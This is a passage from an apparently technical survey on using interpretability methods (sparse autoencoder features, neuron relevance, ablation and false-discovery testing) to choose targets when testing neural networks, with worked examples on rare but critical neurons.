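Even a feature that is easy to describe and active on a test may have no effect on the output. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders for three language models and compared how interpretable each one was with how well it steered. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the hidden state to change what a model writes. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better in about 65% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

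They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the probabilities of the next token. This raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in the smallest model, on a scale from 0 to 2. Among the selected features, τ fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. (Wang and colleagues give the improvement over the best earlier selection method as 52.52%, but that is the difference between two percentage gains over a baseline. The scores themselves are about 30% higher.)

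Steering pushes a feature to unusual strengths, so it is an imperfect guide to what the feature does on an ordinary input. Wang and colleagues still expect feature descriptions to help with filtering and writing data, which is closer to a tester's work. Removing a feature is more informative than steering it for choosing test targets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that removal suggests whether a behaviour needs the feature on the inputs tried, while steering suggests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour.

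Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to predict which output tokens each feature promotes. Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promoted or recognised a coherent group of tokens, by thresholds they set after inspecting examples. They removed a sample of these coherent features, one at a time, and compared each with a feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Removing the coherent feature changed the score of its predicted token more than removing the other feature did in 88% to 100% of the pairs.

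The remaining features may still matter. Some influence where the next layer attends but have no clear connection to any word. A tester who drops every feature whose description sounds irrelevant, as in Feature Activation Coverage, is likely to drop these first.

Whether removing a feature has an effect also depends on the autoencoder. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied the simplest features, which respond to one word and its variants. Removing such a feature significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 layers tested. But with one family of autoencoders, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, apparently because other parts of the model compensated.

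### Testing thousands of features for an effect

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that testing many features can produce many false positives. If 10,000 features have no effect and each test has a 5% false positive rate, about 500 will still appear to have an effect, and a test suite built around them would cover features that don't matter.

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* limits the expected share of such false discoveries. For each feature, the method starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, on one input after another, that removing the feature harms the output. If the feature has no effect, the bets make no money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, no matter when the researcher decides to stop.

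With K features and a false discovery rate of α, the rule accepts the k features with the most money if each has at least K/(αk). Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on the task of finding who receives something, with α = 0.05. Six passed, so each had at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297 units. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. An older method found none on the same data.

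The other 83 candidates have no proven effect, but they may still have one. Features with small effects need more inputs to pass, and a feature may never pass if the network has a working substitute for it. A tester can use the six as high-priority targets but has no good reason to delete the other 83.

### A neuron that decides one case in a thousand

Importance averaged over a sample favours components that matter often. Suppose a network decides from a photograph whether a car should stop. Neuron A responds to red lights, B to a stopped car ahead, and R to the flashing signal at a railway crossing. A sample of 1,000 photographs gives these relevances for the "stop" score:

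| Photographs | Number | A | B | R | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 500 | 5 | 0 | 0 | stop |
| Stopped car | 300 | 0 | 5 | 0 | stop |
| Red light and stopped car | 99 | 5 | 5 | 0 | stop |
| Clear road | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | drive |
| Railway crossing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | stop |
| **Total relevance** | | **2,995** | **1,995** | **5** | |

A tester who keeps the two neurons with the most total relevance keeps A and B. If each has a low and a high cluster, there are four combinations, and one photograph from each of the first four rows covers them all. If R is faulty and never becomes active, the network drives on at the railway crossing, but its accuracy on the sample is still 99.9% and coverage is still 100%. The crossing photograph would add no coverage, because A and B are both low there, as they are on a clear road.

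R would need a relevance above 1,995 on its one photograph to overtake B. Masking doesn't help if the tester averages the result, because masking a working R changes only 0.1% of decisions. The sample may also contain no crossings. If one in 1,000 photographs shows a crossing, a random sample of 1,000 has none 37% of the time, and a sample of 100, the size of RACC's calibration set, has none 90% of the time.

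Autoencoders can also miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. Of the four types of autoencoder they tested, the best recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. If each type had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the best would have stopped at features that appear in about one sample in 1,100, and the others at features that appear in one in 30 to one in 40. Training rewards accurate reconstruction on average, and a rare feature contributes little to that average.

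Studies of feature quality can leave out rare features. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 examples of a feature in two million tokens and applied another filter for shortened texts. The two filters excluded 79% of the features in their million-feature autoencoder. We therefore know least about the reliability of the rare features that a tester would most like to use.

The best reply is to select components for each input separately, as Neuron Path Coverage does. The crossing photograph's critical decision path contains only R. But R is on only one of the 900 paths for "stop", so merging those paths removes R unless the photograph gets its own cluster. The tester could also rank neurons by their highest relevance on any input, which would give R the same rank as A and B. However, this also selects neurons with a single abnormally high value, and it still requires the sample to include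 a crossing.

Li and Subramani's results suggest that averaging importance over a task's inputs can leave out most of the neurons that matter on a single input. With their gradient method, neurons that were important on at least half of a task's inputs made up a median of 3.9% of the neurons important on any one input. For attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the figure was 88.6%. However, these larger components were mostly the same for every task, and removing another task's components did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Larger components therefore give a more stable list than single neurons do, but one that is less specific to the task.

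### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy is to intervene on the components using inputs that played no part in choosing them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does this by using 60% of the data to train an autoencoder, 20% to interpret its features and 20% to test their effects. A feature passes if removing it harms predictions about its concept more than other predictions. Even some features with a strong statistical link to a concept failed. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) adds matched controls, so a feature must also have a larger effect than comparable features.

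Removing each of 65,536 features, one at a time, on 1,000 inputs requires 65.5 million runs, or more than a week at 100 runs per second. Setting a component to zero can also push the network into a state that no real input produces, so the resulting damage may be poor evidence of how much the component matters. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by replacing the component's activation with one from another real input. In that study, setting activations to zero or to their average gave the same overall pattern, but a tester cannot assume this for another model.

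Using several interpretation methods guards against the quirks of any one of them. The tester can keep the components that all methods select or those that any method selects. If two methods each list 100 components and the lists have the Jaccard similarity of 0.23 that Li and Subramani found, about 37 components are on both lists and 163 are on at least one. The shorter selection may miss important components, while the longer one takes a great deal of testing to cover if the targets are combinations, as in DeepImportance. Agreement is also weak evidence when the methods share a flaw, as the positive-only versions of relevance propagation do. Reporting the coverage under each method separately may be more honest.

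Weighting targets by the consequences of a failure addresses rare cases more directly:

weighted coverage = (total weight of the covered targets) / (total weight of all targets)

In the driving example, the tester could give each of the four combinations a weight of 1 and add "R is high" with a weight of 100. The suite without a railway crossing would then have 4/104, or 3.8%, coverage instead of 100%. Safety standards similarly demand stricter criteria where failures are more dangerous. But the weights come from human judgement, and the percentage depends heavily on the weight given to R. The tester must also know that R exists and what it does, which an averaged ranking failed to reveal.

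Black-box tests, which ignore the network's internals, do not have that limitation. Someone who lists the situations in which a car must stop will probably think of railway crossings, and can photograph one without knowing anything about R. Such tests also help check whether the interpretation was worth the effort, just as Kantamneni and colleagues compared features with simpler classifiers. If a suite chosen by internal targets finds no more faults than an equally large one chosen from a list of hazards, the tester can skip computing the internal targets. Black-box tests depend on people to think of the hazard and decide on the right answer, and they are unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger nobody would think to include.
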